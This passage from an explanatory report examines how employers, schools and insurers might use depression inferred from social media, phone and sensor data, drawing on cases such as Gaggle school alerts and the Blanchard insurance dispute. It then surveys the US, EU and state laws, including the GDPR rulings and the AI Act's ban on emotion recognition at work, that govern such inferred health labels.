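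In December 2018, Natasha Singer of the *New York Times* reported on police records of several such visits. In Ohio, a woman told the officer that she had no thoughts of suicide, but he told her she had to go to hospital, by choice or in custody. A visit can go worse than that, particularly where police are armed and the person is frightened or has reason to distrust them. Facebook gave users no way to opt out. A person who knows that a post may bring the police could decide to write nothing, and their friends would lose the chance to notice that something was wrong.

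Facebook left the European Union out of the launch because of EU data protection rules. In November 2020 Instagram, which Meta also owns, began using automated detection there to make posts about suicide and self-harm harder to find. Unlike elsewhere, it didn't pass these posts to reviewers who could call the emergency services.

Comparing suicide rates in countries with and without Facebook's scanning would prove little, because rates differ between countries for many other reasons. Facebook could have run a better test in 2017 by introducing the system region by region in random order and counting emergency admissions, deaths and needless police visits in each. It could still test smaller choices this way, such as whether a helpline message works as well as a police visit when the danger is uncertain.

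## Decisions by employers, schools and insurers

Employers, schools and insurers know the people they assess by name, while advertisers rarely care who is behind a profile. They decide who gets promoted, which pupil should see a counsellor and who keeps receiving sick pay. They also hold much of the data that inference software needs, or can easily ask for it. Reporters have counted the alerts produced by scanning software in schools. For employers and insurers, the tools, sales pitches and new rules are well documented, but there is very little public evidence that an inferred depression label has decided anyone's case.

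### A dashboard for a team of six

Employers lose money when staff are ill, and many in the United States also pay for their staff's health insurance, so an early warning of depression appeals to them. Suppliers can sell a dashboard of team averages more easily than a list of names, because giving managers names would scare staff away.

Suppose an employer's dashboard shows each manager their team's average low-mood score each week, from 0 to 100, without names. Anna, who works in a team of six, goes on holiday one week and switches off her phone, so that week's average covers only the other five.

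| Week | People in the average | Team average | Total of all scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna at work | 6 | 30 | 180 |
| Anna on holiday | 5 | 18 | 90 |

If the other five scores haven't changed, Anna's score is 180 − 90 = 90. Even if each colleague scored four points higher in the first week than in the second, Anna's score would have been 70, far above theirs. Even without this calculation, anyone would notice that the team's mood improved by 12 points the week Anna was away. The staff email's promise that "your manager will never see your individual data" would still be literally true.

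Hiding averages for groups smaller than five wouldn't help here, since the group has at least five people in both weeks. Even with a minimum of ten, a manager could do the same subtraction on a department of eleven.

A dashboard that shows how many team members were flagged, rather than their average score, encourages managers to guess who they are. With the pooled wearable figures from Liu and colleagues (recall 0.89, specificity 0.93), about 58% of six-person teams would have at least one flag if 8% of staff had depression. Only about half of the flagged people would have depression. A manager who sees "1 of 6 at risk" may suspect whoever looks tired.

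Averages over several hundred people are much safer than individual scores and can be useful. If a division's average score rises after a reorganisation, the likely causes are workload or management, which the employer can address without knowing any names. The employer could learn the same thing from an anonymous survey, without using anyone's location or photos.

### Messages, faces and job applications

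Employers can easily analyse work messages because they control the accounts. Software can score the tone of each message and average the results by channel or team. The journalist Brian Merchant writes in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (2026) that a growing number of companies try to monitor or predict workers' emotional states, though this is his impression rather than a count.

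Mood scores from messages are probably unreliable for individuals. Caption tone was a poor guide to mood on Instagram, and many of the teenagers' keyboard entries about suicide were jokes. Software could likewise misread an engineer who types "this release is killing me." People also write more guardedly at work than to friends, so the signals that Birnbaum and colleagues found in private messages may be missing from a work channel.

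Employers could also use cameras to monitor workers' emotions. *WELD* (2025) is a dataset of workers' facial expressions, recorded over several years in one small-team workplace. It draws on the idea of using an organisation's existing security equipment, so that workers don't need to wear or charge anything. The dataset is good evidence that this kind of long-term monitoring is feasible, but not that managers have used scores based on facial expressions against staff. The EU bans emotion recognition at work and in education except for medical or safety reasons.

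Recruiters can look at an applicant's public posts before an interview, and an LLM can now summarise years of them in minutes. A recruiter who asked the LLM whether a candidate "seems resilient" could get much the same answer as one who asked about depression. The applicant would see only a rejection, which is one reason documented cases would be scarce even if the practice were common.

The best-known US lawsuit over software that screens job applicants concerns a different kind of data. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through employers' websites that used Workday's software, and alleges that the software discriminated against him by race, age and disability. National Law Review's *The Federal Government Quietly Removed Its AI Hiring Guidance* (2026) reports that in May 2025 a court allowed the age claims to proceed on behalf of applicants nationwide. Workday disclosed that employers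 had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software. A mood score added to a system of that size could affect a very large number of people before anyone noticed.

### How workers respond to emotion monitoring

According to the literature review in *AnnoSense* (2025), workers in earlier studies described emotion tracking as invasive and frightening, and associated it with a loss of control. Their concerns covered tracking on social media and in daily life as well as at work.

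Larger surveys cover monitoring in general. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) cites research by Milanez and colleagues in which 29% reported discomfort with monitoring and 23% reported harm to job satisfaction. The same research found software that manages workers in 90% of the US sample and 79% of the European one. Most people may therefore tolerate software that assigns their tasks or tracks their hours, but the surveys don't establish that they would accept software that estimates whether they are depressed.

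The review also covers an experiment with online workers, who performed about as well under an AI manager as under a human one and rated the two equally fair. People doing short online tasks have less to lose than staff who see the same manager every day, so that result may not carry over to an office.

Some workers see a use for mood sensing when it benefits the whole group. Participants in *Towards Smart Workplaces* (2025) expected that an office able to sense a group's mood would communicate it and respond to it. The paper also warns that such systems may misread emotions, and that workers may passively accept what a system does without knowing the reasons. It suggests combining sensors with people's own reports, which would at least give a worker the chance to say that he is tired rather than depressed.

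### Medical questions at work

In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) limits what employers with at least 15 staff may find out about health. Depression can count as a disability.

| Stage | What the ADA allows |
|---|---|
| Before a job offer | No medical examinations and no questions about disability |
| After an offer, before work starts | Both, if every new employee in the same kind of job faces them |
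| During employment | Both, if they are job-related and a business necessity |
| Wellness programme | Both, if taking part is voluntary and the results stay confidential |

Britain's Equality Act 2010 also restricts health questions before a job offer.

A wellbeing app would normally rely on the last row, but it is unclear how large a reward employers can offer before taking part stops being "voluntary". A court threw out the federal rule on the size of these rewards, and nothing has replaced it. If the invented employer cut insurance premiums for staff who installed the app, refusing would cost Anna money.

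The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the ADA at work, applied these rules to sensors in *Wearables in the Workplace* in December 2024. Its examples included smart watches that monitor a worker's mental condition and helmets that detect emotions. The law firm Hunton's summary says an employer that uses a wearable to collect information about mental conditions may be conducting a medical examination. Another law firm, Groom Law Group, says that telling staff to provide health information for use with the device may count as a disability-related question.

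The EEOC has since withdrawn the fact sheet. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that the agency also removed its 2022 guidance on AI and the ADA. The agency's AI guidance was still missing when National Law Review checked in March 2026. The withdrawn documents only explained existing law, so the ADA's limits still apply.

Even in its original form, the fact sheet covered only devices worn on the body, whereas the hypothetical app uses data from a phone and an Instagram account. Software designed to estimate whether an employee has depression probably counts as seeking medical information, whatever data it uses. The app's supplier could argue that it only analyses data staff have agreed to share, and so doesn't examine or question anyone. An employer whose software measures "engagement" and happens to pick up signs of depression would have a stronger defence.

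The ADA also protects people whom an employer wrongly believes to have a disability. If the invented employer demoted Ben because of his false depression label, he could bring a claim even though he is well, but he would first have to find out that the label existed.

Federal enforcement has also narrowed. Under a 2025 executive order, the EEOC is abandoning claims of *disparate impact*, in which a seemingly neutral rule unintentionally disadvantages a protected group. Seyfarth Shaw reports that the agency told its offices to close all investigations based only on that theory by 30 September 2025. If the app counts time at home as a warning sign and therefore gives worse scores to staff who use wheelchairs, those staff could still sue, but they would have to pay for the investigation and statistics themselves. Claims about forbidden medical questions don't depend on disparate impact.

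### State rules on automated decisions

States have written most of the new US rules. The table combines descriptions from National Law Review, Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) and *A view from DC* (2026) by Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the privacy association IAPP.

| State | Rule | Date | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Civil rights regulations | In force since October 2025 | Ban automated systems that discriminate, with or without intent, and extend liability to suppliers |
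| California | AB 1883 | Signed September 2026 | Restricts AI surveillance that infers workers' emotions |
| California | SB 947 | Signed September 2026 | Stops employers relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss |
| California | Privacy regulations | From 1 January 2027 | Require notice, access to the output, and usually an opt-out or a human appeal |
| Illinois | HB 3773 | In force since January 2026 | Requires notice of AI use and bans AI that has a discriminatory effect |
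| Texas | Responsible AI Governance Act | In force since January 2026 | Bans AI only if someone intends to discriminate |
| Colorado | SB 26-189 | From 1 January 2027 | Requires notice, and an explanation after an adverse decision |

AB 1883 is the only one of these aimed at emotion monitoring. Merchant calls it a ban on using AI to monitor or predict workers' emotional states, while Xinhua describes it as a restriction. The law's definitions will matter a lot, because a supplier could argue that its product predicts a health condition rather than an emotion.

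In the invented case of Carla's promotion, the panel saw her score but made the decision itself. California's privacy regulations on automated decisions apply only when software substantially replaces human judgement. They wouldn't apply here if the panel members understood the score, weighed it with other information and had the authority to ignore it. Colorado's law covers software that guides or assists a decision, as long as the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. If her score met that test, Carla could receive an explanation of its role.

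Zweifel-Keegan explains that people in Colorado can ask to correct inaccurate personal data used in a decision, but not opinions, predictions or scores. If the app had recorded Carla's home as a hospital, she could have that fixed, but she still couldn't correct a wrong score based on accurate records.

Colorado's general privacy law excludes employees, but SB 26-189 gives both employees and job applicants rights to notice, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. Proskauer, another law firm, advises employers to check any software they use in decisions on hiring, promotion, pay or performance.

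According to Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Colorado's attorney general plans to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adapt. Crenshaw objects that this promise doesn't bind the state and leaves businesses nothing firm to plan around, and asks for at least twelve months after the final rules appear. The complaint is fair, since the state plans to issue those rules shortly before they take effect. But under this approach, an employer who carelessly let Carla's score reach the panel might face no penalty.

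Rules that depend on complaints also work badly when people can't see what happened to them. New York City has required bias audits of AI hiring tools since July 2023, and the department that enforces the rule received two complaints in two years. State auditors reviewed 32 employers' websites and found at least 17 possible violations that the department had missed, National Law Review reports.

### Schools that scan pupils' accounts

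If a school overlooks a suicidal message, a pupil may die, and people will ask why nobody read it. Responding to a false alarm takes the school only a short conversation. Schools therefore have good reason to accept many false alarms, although pupils bear most of the resulting harm.

US schools often issue laptops and accounts, which gives them access to what pupils write. About 1,500 school districts use software from Gaggle, which can scan emails, documents, calendar entries and links in a pupil's Google or Microsoft account, according to the AI Incident Database. Gaggle says trained staff check flagged material before it reaches the school. Pupils suing one district allege that outside contractors do this work.

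The best figures on false alarms come from the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, whose records the Associated Press obtained and analyzed (Fortune, 2025). Gaggle's monitoring software sent the district more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. Officials judged almost two thirds of them to be nonissues, including more than 200 triggered by homework.

About one alert in three was therefore worth following up, a much higher share than the Instagram classifiers achieve on the invented workforce. This is to be expected, since Gaggle's software analyses what pupils say rather than the colours in their photos. But Gaggle's reviewers had supposedly already removed the obvious mistakes. The figures also don't include the number of pupils in danger whom the system missed, so nobody can calculate its recall.

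Between October 2023 and October 2024, AI monitoring flagged nearly 2,200 pupils in Vancouver, Washington, about 10% of the district and about one in four pupils at its arts school. One girl there had to see the principal about a short story with a mildly violent scene. These findings come from a *Seattle Times* and AP investigation, republished by Value the Markets as *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*. Schools where pupils write more fiction probably generate more false alarms, so a high alert rate is weak evidence that a school has more troubled pupils.

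### What happens after an alert

Some alerts lead to help. A counsellor in Vancouver said the alerts let her meet and build relationships with pupils she didn't know. Educators elsewhere say early warnings have saved lives. This is plausible because a pupil who writes about suicide in a school document at night may have told nobody else.

Gaggle claims to have saved 5,790 lives between 2018 and 2023, but EFF, a digital rights group, points out that the company designed the measure itself. Independent studies haven't shown that surveillance like Gaggle's makes pupils safer, according to Value the Markets' *Takeaways from our investigation on AI-powered school surveillance*.

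Other alerts have done harm. In the most serious case AP describes, a girl made an online comment that her mother, Lesley Mathis, calls wrong and stupid but clearly not a threat. WUSF (2025) reports that a court sentenced the girl to eight weeks of house arrest, 20 days at an alternative school and a psychological evaluation. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school hadn't used the system properly and should have treated the comment as a teachable moment. He may be right, but the company can't control what a school or the police do with an alert. This case involved a supposed threat, not depression, but a suicide alert can reach the same officials.

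The records are sensitive even when the adults respond well. During the investigation in Washington, school officials accidentally gave reporters links without password protection to pupils' writing, some of it about suicide attempts. Gaggle now requires a login after 72 hours. It says the links must stay open until then so that a school's emergency contacts can respond quickly, often on their phones late at night. This is a reasonable argument, but it means that anyone with the link can read the pupil's writing for three days.

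By December 2023, a month after the Lawrence school district began using Gaggle, the software's alerts had overwhelmed staff and the superintendent was blaming insufficient training, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students’ computer use has ‘inundated’ district*. Officials later called in nearly an entire photography class over supposed nudity, and all the students involved said there was none.

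Nine current and former pupils then sued the district, alleging that it searched every pupil's expression without suspicion of wrongdoing, according to the Lawrence Journal-World. Their argument has some legal basis, because since 1985 the US Supreme Court has required schools to have reasonable grounds for searching a pupil. The district can reply that it owns the accounts and that pupils know this.

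The district later asked the judge to dismiss the case, partly because it had stopped using Gaggle. Smith reported in *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit* that the district hadn't told the court about its new software, ManagedMethods, which monitors the same kinds of material. According to the blog Signegy, a judge ruled in April 2026 that changing supplier didn't end the dispute.

In the United States, the federal Children's Internet Protection Act requires schools that receive certain internet subsidies to monitor pupils' online activity, but it doesn't require them to track identifiable pupils. Under the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act, parents can inspect a child's education records until the child turns 18 and can ask the school to correct errors. If the school files an alert as an education record, a parent can challenge it if it is false, but could also learn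 from it that their teenager wrote about being afraid of them.

None of these cases involves a school that inferred depression from a pupil's behaviour and used the result in grading, admissions or exclusion. The software looked for worrying words, and the harm came mostly from how adults reacted to them.

### Nathalie Blanchard's photos

The best-known insurance case, from 2009, involved no software. Nathalie Blanchard, an IBM employee in Bromont, Quebec, had been on leave with major depression for at least a year when her monthly sick-leave benefits from the insurer Manulife stopped that autumn. When she called to ask why, she said, the company told her that she was available to work because of Facebook (AP, in *Canadian woman loses benefits over Facebook photo* (2009)). Her insurance agent described pictures of her having a good time, including photos from a beach holiday, a birthday party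 and a Chippendales show.

Blanchard said she was following her doctor's advice to try to have fun. According to Canadian HR Reporter's *Insurance agent saw photos of employee at a bar and on vacation*, the agent told her that the photos proved she was no longer depressed. Her lawyer replied that Facebook wasn't suitable for judging someone's mental state and asked for a new psychiatric evaluation.

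Manulife's spokesman, Tom Nunn, told CTV News that the company wouldn't refuse or end a valid claim "solely based on information published on websites" like Facebook. That doesn't rule out the photos having been one reason among several. Manulife may also have had medical evidence that it couldn't discuss publicly. Time reported that a Quebec court would hear the case on 8 December, so the November press coverage records what each side said but doesn't establish why the payments stopped.

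The inference attributed to the agent was weak whatever the reason. Doctors commonly encourage people with depression to plan enjoyable activities as part of their treatment, so the photos could show a patient following her treatment. People also choose cheerful moments to post. Guntuku and colleagues found that depression was linked to smiling less in profile pictures, but this was an average over thousands of people, so a smile wouldn't rule out depression in any one person.

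The usual concern about inferred labels is a false positive, which could raise the price of insurance for someone like Ben, because insurers have a financial reason to find signs of depression in applicants. This case raises the opposite concern, a false negative, because an insurer saves money if someone claiming benefits for depression shows no signs of it. If an insurer treated an unflagged result from either Instagram classifier as proof of recovery, it would cut off benefits for many people who were still ill.

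### Which insurance may depend on health

In the United States, health insurers selling individual or small-employer plans that follow the Affordable Care Act can't refuse someone or charge more because of a past diagnosis. They can vary the price by age, location, family size and tobacco use. A depression score should therefore have no direct effect on those premiums. Life insurers can generally consider an applicant's health, as can companies that sell individual disability or long-term care insurance.

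Employers often buy disability insurance for all their staff at once, usually without asking each person about their health. Blanchard's cover came through her employer. Under such policies, information about an employee's mood matters mostly when they make a claim.

The idea that insurers might use online traces dates back to at least 2012, when a column in the legal magazine Verdict warned that membership of an organisation concerned with depression might one day affect someone's ability to buy insurance. By then, the data broker Acxiom was collecting a limited amount of public information from social networks, though it said this helped clients understand customers' preferences.

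### New York's two letters

New York's insurance regulator, the Department of Financial Services, spent 18 months asking 160 life insurers about the data they used. It found companies selling models that they claimed could predict a person's health from shopping, social media, internet and phone use, and how the person looked in photographs, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2019). The invented app reads largely the same data.

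Only one of the 160 insurers said it used social media, shopping or internet activity to decide on applications, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article republished in ProgramBusiness' *New York Insurers Can Evaluate Your Social Media Use*. The number came from an unnamed person familiar with the findings and depends on insurers' own answers. It is still the closest thing to a count of insurers using such data, and it suggests that suppliers were much more eager to sell the data than insurers were to buy it.

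In January 2019, New York's Department of Financial Services told life insurers that they could use outside data if they could show that it didn't discriminate unfairly. According to Privacy International's *New York state issues regulations for insurers using non-traditional data scoring*, regulators wanted rules in place before the practice spread and were concerned that consumers didn't know about the data.

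A second letter, in July 2024, covers AI as well as outside data in setting prices and deciding whom to insure. Mayer Brown's *New York State Department of Financial Services Adopts AI Guidance* (2024) lists the main expectations, including that insurers show the data are *actuarially valid*, meaning that they predict insurance costs. The law firm Alston & Bird (2024) describes a three-step assessment that insurers must document. The insurer checks first whether the system disadvantages some groups, then whether there is a legitimate reason for the difference, and finally whether a less discriminatory method would work.

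Most of the classifiers in earlier sections would have difficulty passing the actuarial test. A depression score that is wrong nine times out of ten in an ordinary population is a poor predictor of depression, let alone of early death or long sick leave. But a more accurate score might pass. The test therefore protects Ben better than Anna, whose depression might predict higher costs.

### Colorado's untested testing rule

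Colorado passed a law in 2021 to protect consumers from unfair discrimination when insurers use outside data and algorithms. The protected characteristics include disability, according to the Colorado Division of Insurance's *SB21-169 and Life Insurance* (2023). The state regulated life insurers first and extended the rules to car and health insurers in October 2025.

Under the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025), "external consumer data" includes social media habits, locations, biometric data and data from connected devices. It also includes risk scores derived from such data, so the rules would cover a depression score based on photos or GPS records if an insurer used it. Insurers must keep an inventory of these sources and models, and their boards must oversee them. An insurer remains responsible for any score it buys from a supplier. Insurers must give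 anyone who receives an adverse decision enough information to take "meaningful action".

The regulation has two large gaps for people with depression. First, it requires insurers to look for unfair discrimination only by race, although the 2021 law also protects people with disabilities. An insurer could therefore pass every check without examining how its model treats people with mental illness. Second, the state hasn't yet adopted rules on how to test for discrimination. It waived the duty to report test results in 2024 and 2025, according to the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025). In June 2026 it extended the waiver until it adopts those rules, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*.

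Some of the delay is understandable. Insurers rarely record customers' race, let alone whether they have depression, so to test for unfair treatment on either basis they have to estimate this information or ask for it. Testing whether people with depression are treated unfairly could therefore require insurers to collect information that those people would rather keep private.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

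Some insurers do use outside data. The Actuarial Review notes that Colorado's rules now explicitly cover *telematics*, the data on how someone drives that car insurers use to set prices. These data come from a phone or a device in the car and can include location. That makes car insurance the most plausible place for an insurer to acquire movement data, but pricing a policy on braking and mileage isn't evidence that anyone is estimating the driver's mood.

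The regulations and legal commentary of 2025 and 2026 don't identify an insurer that set a price or refused a customer because of depression inferred from photos or phone data. Regulators named these data sources because insurers might use them, and the New York count dates from before LLMs made such inferences easy. An insurer that didn't build its own software could most easily get a score from a broker's list of people with predicted ailments, like the one Kim was offered.

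Colorado could find out how many insurers use social media or location data. Insurers that use outside data must report to the state each year, and those that don't must file a signed statement saying so. The filings are subject to confidentiality rules, but the Division of Insurance could ask about social media and location data and publish the total without naming any insurer.

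## Which laws cover an inferred diagnosis

Rules on hiring, dismissal and insurance mostly apply when somebody makes a decision about a person. Privacy laws can apply earlier, when software first labels someone as depressed or anxious, but only if they protect health conclusions drawn from non-health data, such as location records or the colours in a photo. EU law protects such conclusions, and so does Washington State law, with an exception that matters for employees. US federal law mostly doesn't protect them.

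### The GDPR and three court rulings

Article 4(15) of the GDPR defines health data as personal data "related to the physical or mental health" of someone "which reveal information about his or her health status". The definition doesn't require a doctor or a diagnosis. Article 9(1) prohibits collecting, storing, analysing or otherwise processing such data unless an exception in Article 9(2) applies.

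A depression score with Anna's name on it easily fits this definition. It is less clear whether the location and sleep records behind the score also do, since people would not ordinarily call a list of coordinates a medical record. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has read the protected categories broadly in three judgments since 2022.

Lithuania required the heads of publicly funded organisations to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission put most of each declaration online. A declaration could name a spouse or partner, and in *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (Case C-184/20, 2022) the Court of Justice of the EU noted that publishing such a name could reveal someone's sexual orientation. Matheson's law firm summary, *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"*, explains that anyone who processes data that indirectly reveal a sensitive fact now needs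 an Article 9 exception as well as an ordinary legal basis. Van Bael & Bellis' *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data* warns that deleting the sensitive fields from a database may not be enough, because the remaining fields can act as proxies. The invented supplier therefore couldn't safely avoid Article 9 by deleting the questionnaire answers and keeping the sleep records.

Case C-252/21 concerned Facebook, which collected data about its users' visits to other websites and apps and linked them to their accounts. Under the ruling, reproduced in FRA's *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement*, Article 9 applies if a site relates to a sensitive category and the data allow someone to learn a sensitive fact about the user or another person. On this reading, tracking code on the invented app's low-mood page would probably send special category data to an advertising platform, even if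 it sent no questionnaire answers.

The most useful judgment for inferred labels is *Lindenapotheke* (Case C-21/23, 2024), in which the Court of Justice of the EU held that data count as health data if they can reveal someone's health through "an intellectual operation involving collation or deduction". A German pharmacist had sold non-prescription medicines on Amazon, and a competitor sued because customers hadn't consented to the use of their health data. The order form asked only for details such as a name, an address and the product. The definition applies even though the buyer might be ordering for somebody else, which makes any conclusion about the buyer's health only probable.

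The court also held that the prohibition applies whether or not the information is correct, and whether or not the company set out to learn something sensitive. A supplier therefore can't argue that Ben's score isn't health data because he is well, or because the classifier is barely better than chance. The prohibition also covers people other than the user, so it protects Anna in the case where she never installed the app and was identified through Carla's calendar.

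Verfassungsblog (2025), a site for legal scholars, notes that Article 9 is hard to apply in practice because AI can make almost any data relevant to a sensitive trait. Under the broad reading, if every location record can reveal depression, every map app processes health data. The Court hasn't decided how reliable a deduction must be for the underlying data to count as health data. A medicine has a known use, while movement data are only weakly linked to depression, so a map app that never tries to infer mood has a decent argument that its records fall outside Article 9. The invented app can't make that argument because its purpose is to infer mood.

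### What the employer would need

Explicit consent is the exception most app suppliers would use. The judges in *Lindenapotheke* said the person must first receive an accurate, complete and easily understandable account of the processing and its purposes. The Court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-21/23* (2024), applies this to the pharmacist, who must inform customers and ask for their explicit consent. The invented staff email has a tick box, but it would fail because it doesn't mention a depression score.

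Even a better email might not obtain valid consent. Consent must be freely given, which recital 43 of the GDPR treats as unlikely where one side has much more power. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, thinks employees are unlikely to be able to refuse their employer freely. Under the Facebook ruling, a company's dominant position doesn't automatically invalidate consent, but the company has to prove that users chose freely. An employer would probably have to prove something similar, which would be harder if it had a list showing who had declined.

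Article 9(2)(h) allows processing for occupational medicine, including assessing whether an employee can work. It requires a professional bound by secrecy, so a company doctor might be able to use a score that the personnel department couldn't. An employer also needs an ordinary legal basis under Article 6. Under the Facebook ruling, an employer can rely on "legitimate interests" only if the processing is strictly necessary and no less intrusive method would work just as well. A voluntary questionnaire seems to be less intrusive and equally effective.

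A developer might turn instead to the exception for data that a person has "manifestly made public". According to the Facebook ruling, someone who fills in a form or taps a "Like" button makes that information public only if they explicitly chose beforehand to show it to an unlimited number of people. Posts shared with friends would therefore fall outside the exception. Anna's public photos are a harder case, because she did choose to publish them. But she published a picture of a harbour, and somebody else drew the conclusion about her health. The Court hasn't ruled on that distinction, though drawing it would fit the purpose of the exception.

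People can also ask for a copy of their data and have it corrected or deleted, under Articles 15 to 17. Correcting a prediction is awkward. If the app recorded that Ben was "70% likely to be depressed", that would be an accurate record of what the software calculated, and Ben would have to show that the statement about him is wrong. Regulators' guidelines do apply the right to correction to scores as well as to the data behind them. Deletion is usually simpler, since a company that relied on consent normally has to erase the data once the person withdraws consent.

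The most relevant case for Carla is *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, 2023), about a German credit agency. Article 22 restricts decisions made solely by software, and the agency argued that it only supplied a number. The Court held that producing the score is itself such a decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. Carla could probably invoke Article 22 if the panel ranked candidates by resilience score, but probably not if its members gave the score a little weight alongside her references. Article 9 would still apply to the score in that case.

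### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. A leaked draft would have removed most of the protection for inferred labels. According to Gibson Dunn's *EU Digital Omnibus Package* (2025), the draft limited Article 9 to data that "directly reveal" a trait, such as health status. PYMNTS, a news site, reports that the draft excluded information obtained through "comparison, cross-referencing, collation or deduction". The Court had used nearly the same wording to explain why inferred data is protected.

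The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, gave an example similar to the invented app in its *Briefing on the leaked EU Digital Omnibus proposals* (2025). A courier company tracks work phones, notices that an employee regularly visits a clinic at lunchtime and infers an illness. Under the leaked text, the company could have kept that inference on file for decisions about promotions or layoffs.

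The Commission dropped the change before publishing its proposal. Anu Talus, who chairs the EDPB, said she was "quite relieved", as reported by Newman (2025), in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*. Other parts survived, and some of them affect depression scores indirectly:

- The proposal narrowed the definition of personal data, so that a file without names might not count as personal data for a holder who can't identify the people in it. The Ada Lovelace Institute had warned that a broker could then sell detailed profiles under user IDs without considering whether the buyer could identify anyone.
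- A new exception would let developers keep some sensitive data that end up in AI systems incidentally.
- A broader definition of scientific research would come with exemptions from some GDPR duties.

*Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, a conference presentation, summarises the regulators' joint opinion of February 2026. The regulators opposed the new definition of personal data and wanted a clearer limit on the AI exception, but supported a common definition of research.

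The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that they kept the existing definition of personal data. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that they also added safeguards to the AI exception and backed exemptions for research. Nothing can become law until the European Parliament agrees its own position and the two sides negotiate. In December 2026 the Swedish business federation reported that Parliament's talks had paused over divisions in its largest group, the centre-right EPP (Svenskt Näringsliv, *Digital Omnibus*), so the court rulings still apply in full.

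### The AI Act's ban and its limit to biometric data

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that "infer emotions of a natural person" at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Consent doesn't lift the ban, so the employer couldn't rely on Anna having ticked a box. But the ban probably covers only part of what the invented app does.

Article 5(1)(f) doesn't mention biometric data, but the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system does. In its February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, the Commission also limits the ban to systems that use biometric data. The Act defines biometric data as data produced by technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Unlike under the GDPR, the data don't have to identify the person. The Commission's examples cover facial expressions, the way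 someone types and the text they write. The other rows of the table apply the same definition.

| What the app analyses | Biometric? | Does the workplace ban apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Facial expression in a photo | Yes | Yes |
| Typing rhythm | Yes | Yes |
| Heart rate from a wristband | Probably | Probably |
| Words typed | No | No |
| Average colour of a photo | No | No |
| Places visited | Probably not | Probably not |

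A supplier could remove the face analysis from its app and still sell a depression score to employers. The score would lose little accuracy, because text usually predicts depression better than faces do. A claimant could argue that a person's daily movements are a "behavioural characteristic". That argument has some basis, since four location points can single out a person's record. The Commission's guidelines don't bind the Court of Justice, which could read the ban more broadly.

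Another uncertainty is whether depression is an emotion. Recital 18 lists feelings such as sadness and shame, and excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. For face-reading systems, the Commission's guidelines clearly reject the argument that a product qualifies for the medical exception because it detects an illness. They confine the exception mainly to therapeutic uses of approved medical devices, exclude general monitoring of stress at work, and give a system meant to detect burnout or depression among staff or students as an example of what remains banned.

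Outside work and education, the AI Act permits emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk and requires those who use it to tell the people exposed to it. Stan (2026) reports in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that the EU has been delaying parts of the Act. In June 2026, Parliament approved simplifications meant to keep the law's main provisions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026).

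### HIPAA and the FTC's powers

The main US health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), protects health data only when certain people or organizations hold it. These are health insurers, most clinics and doctors, the clearing houses that process their bills, and contractors who handle data for any of them. HIPAA protects an inference of depression that a hospital's contractor makes from a patient's phone records, but usually not the same inference made from the same records by a wellbeing app that the person downloaded.

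Whether Anna's score has federal protection can therefore depend on how her employer offers the wellness programme. According to guidance from the Department of Health and Human Services, HIPAA covers the programme's data when the employer offers it as part of its group health plan, but not when the employer offers it directly. Few employees would know which arrangement they had joined, and the app would look the same in both cases.

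The FTC can fill some of this gap by enforcing Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" by most companies and has no special category for health. It works best when a company has broken a promise, as in the BetterHelp case. A practice can be unfair even without a lie if it causes substantial harm that people can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Selling Anna's score to strangers might meet that test, but calculating it after a vague notice probably wouldn't on its own. The Act gives Anna no right to see the score or to sue.

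The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule requires companies outside HIPAA to notify people when their health records leak or when the company shares them without permission. When the FTC revised the rule in 2024, it explained that the covered information includes health information "inferred from non-health-related data points", such as location and recent purchases. No other federal text comes as close to naming an inferred diagnosis, but the rule only requires notice after the information has been exposed.

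Recent federal changes mostly point towards less protection. The FTC has rescinded its policy on breach warnings from health apps. It can't repeal the 2009 statute behind the breach rule, but it decides how far to apply the rule to ordinary apps. A December 2025 executive order directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. California's restriction on emotion monitoring looks more vulnerable to such a challenge than a health-data law does. However, the Health Information Privacy Reform Act, which Senator Bill Cassidy introduced in November 2025, would extend HIPAA-style protection to apps and wearables.

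### Washington's law and the other states

Washington's My Health My Data Act, in force for most companies since March 2024, protects information that identifies a person's past, present or future physical or mental health, including information "derived or extrapolated from nonhealth information". It mentions inferences made by algorithms or machine learning. It also defines "collect" to include "infer" and "derive", so a company collects health data when it calculates a depression score, even if it already held the raw records lawfully.

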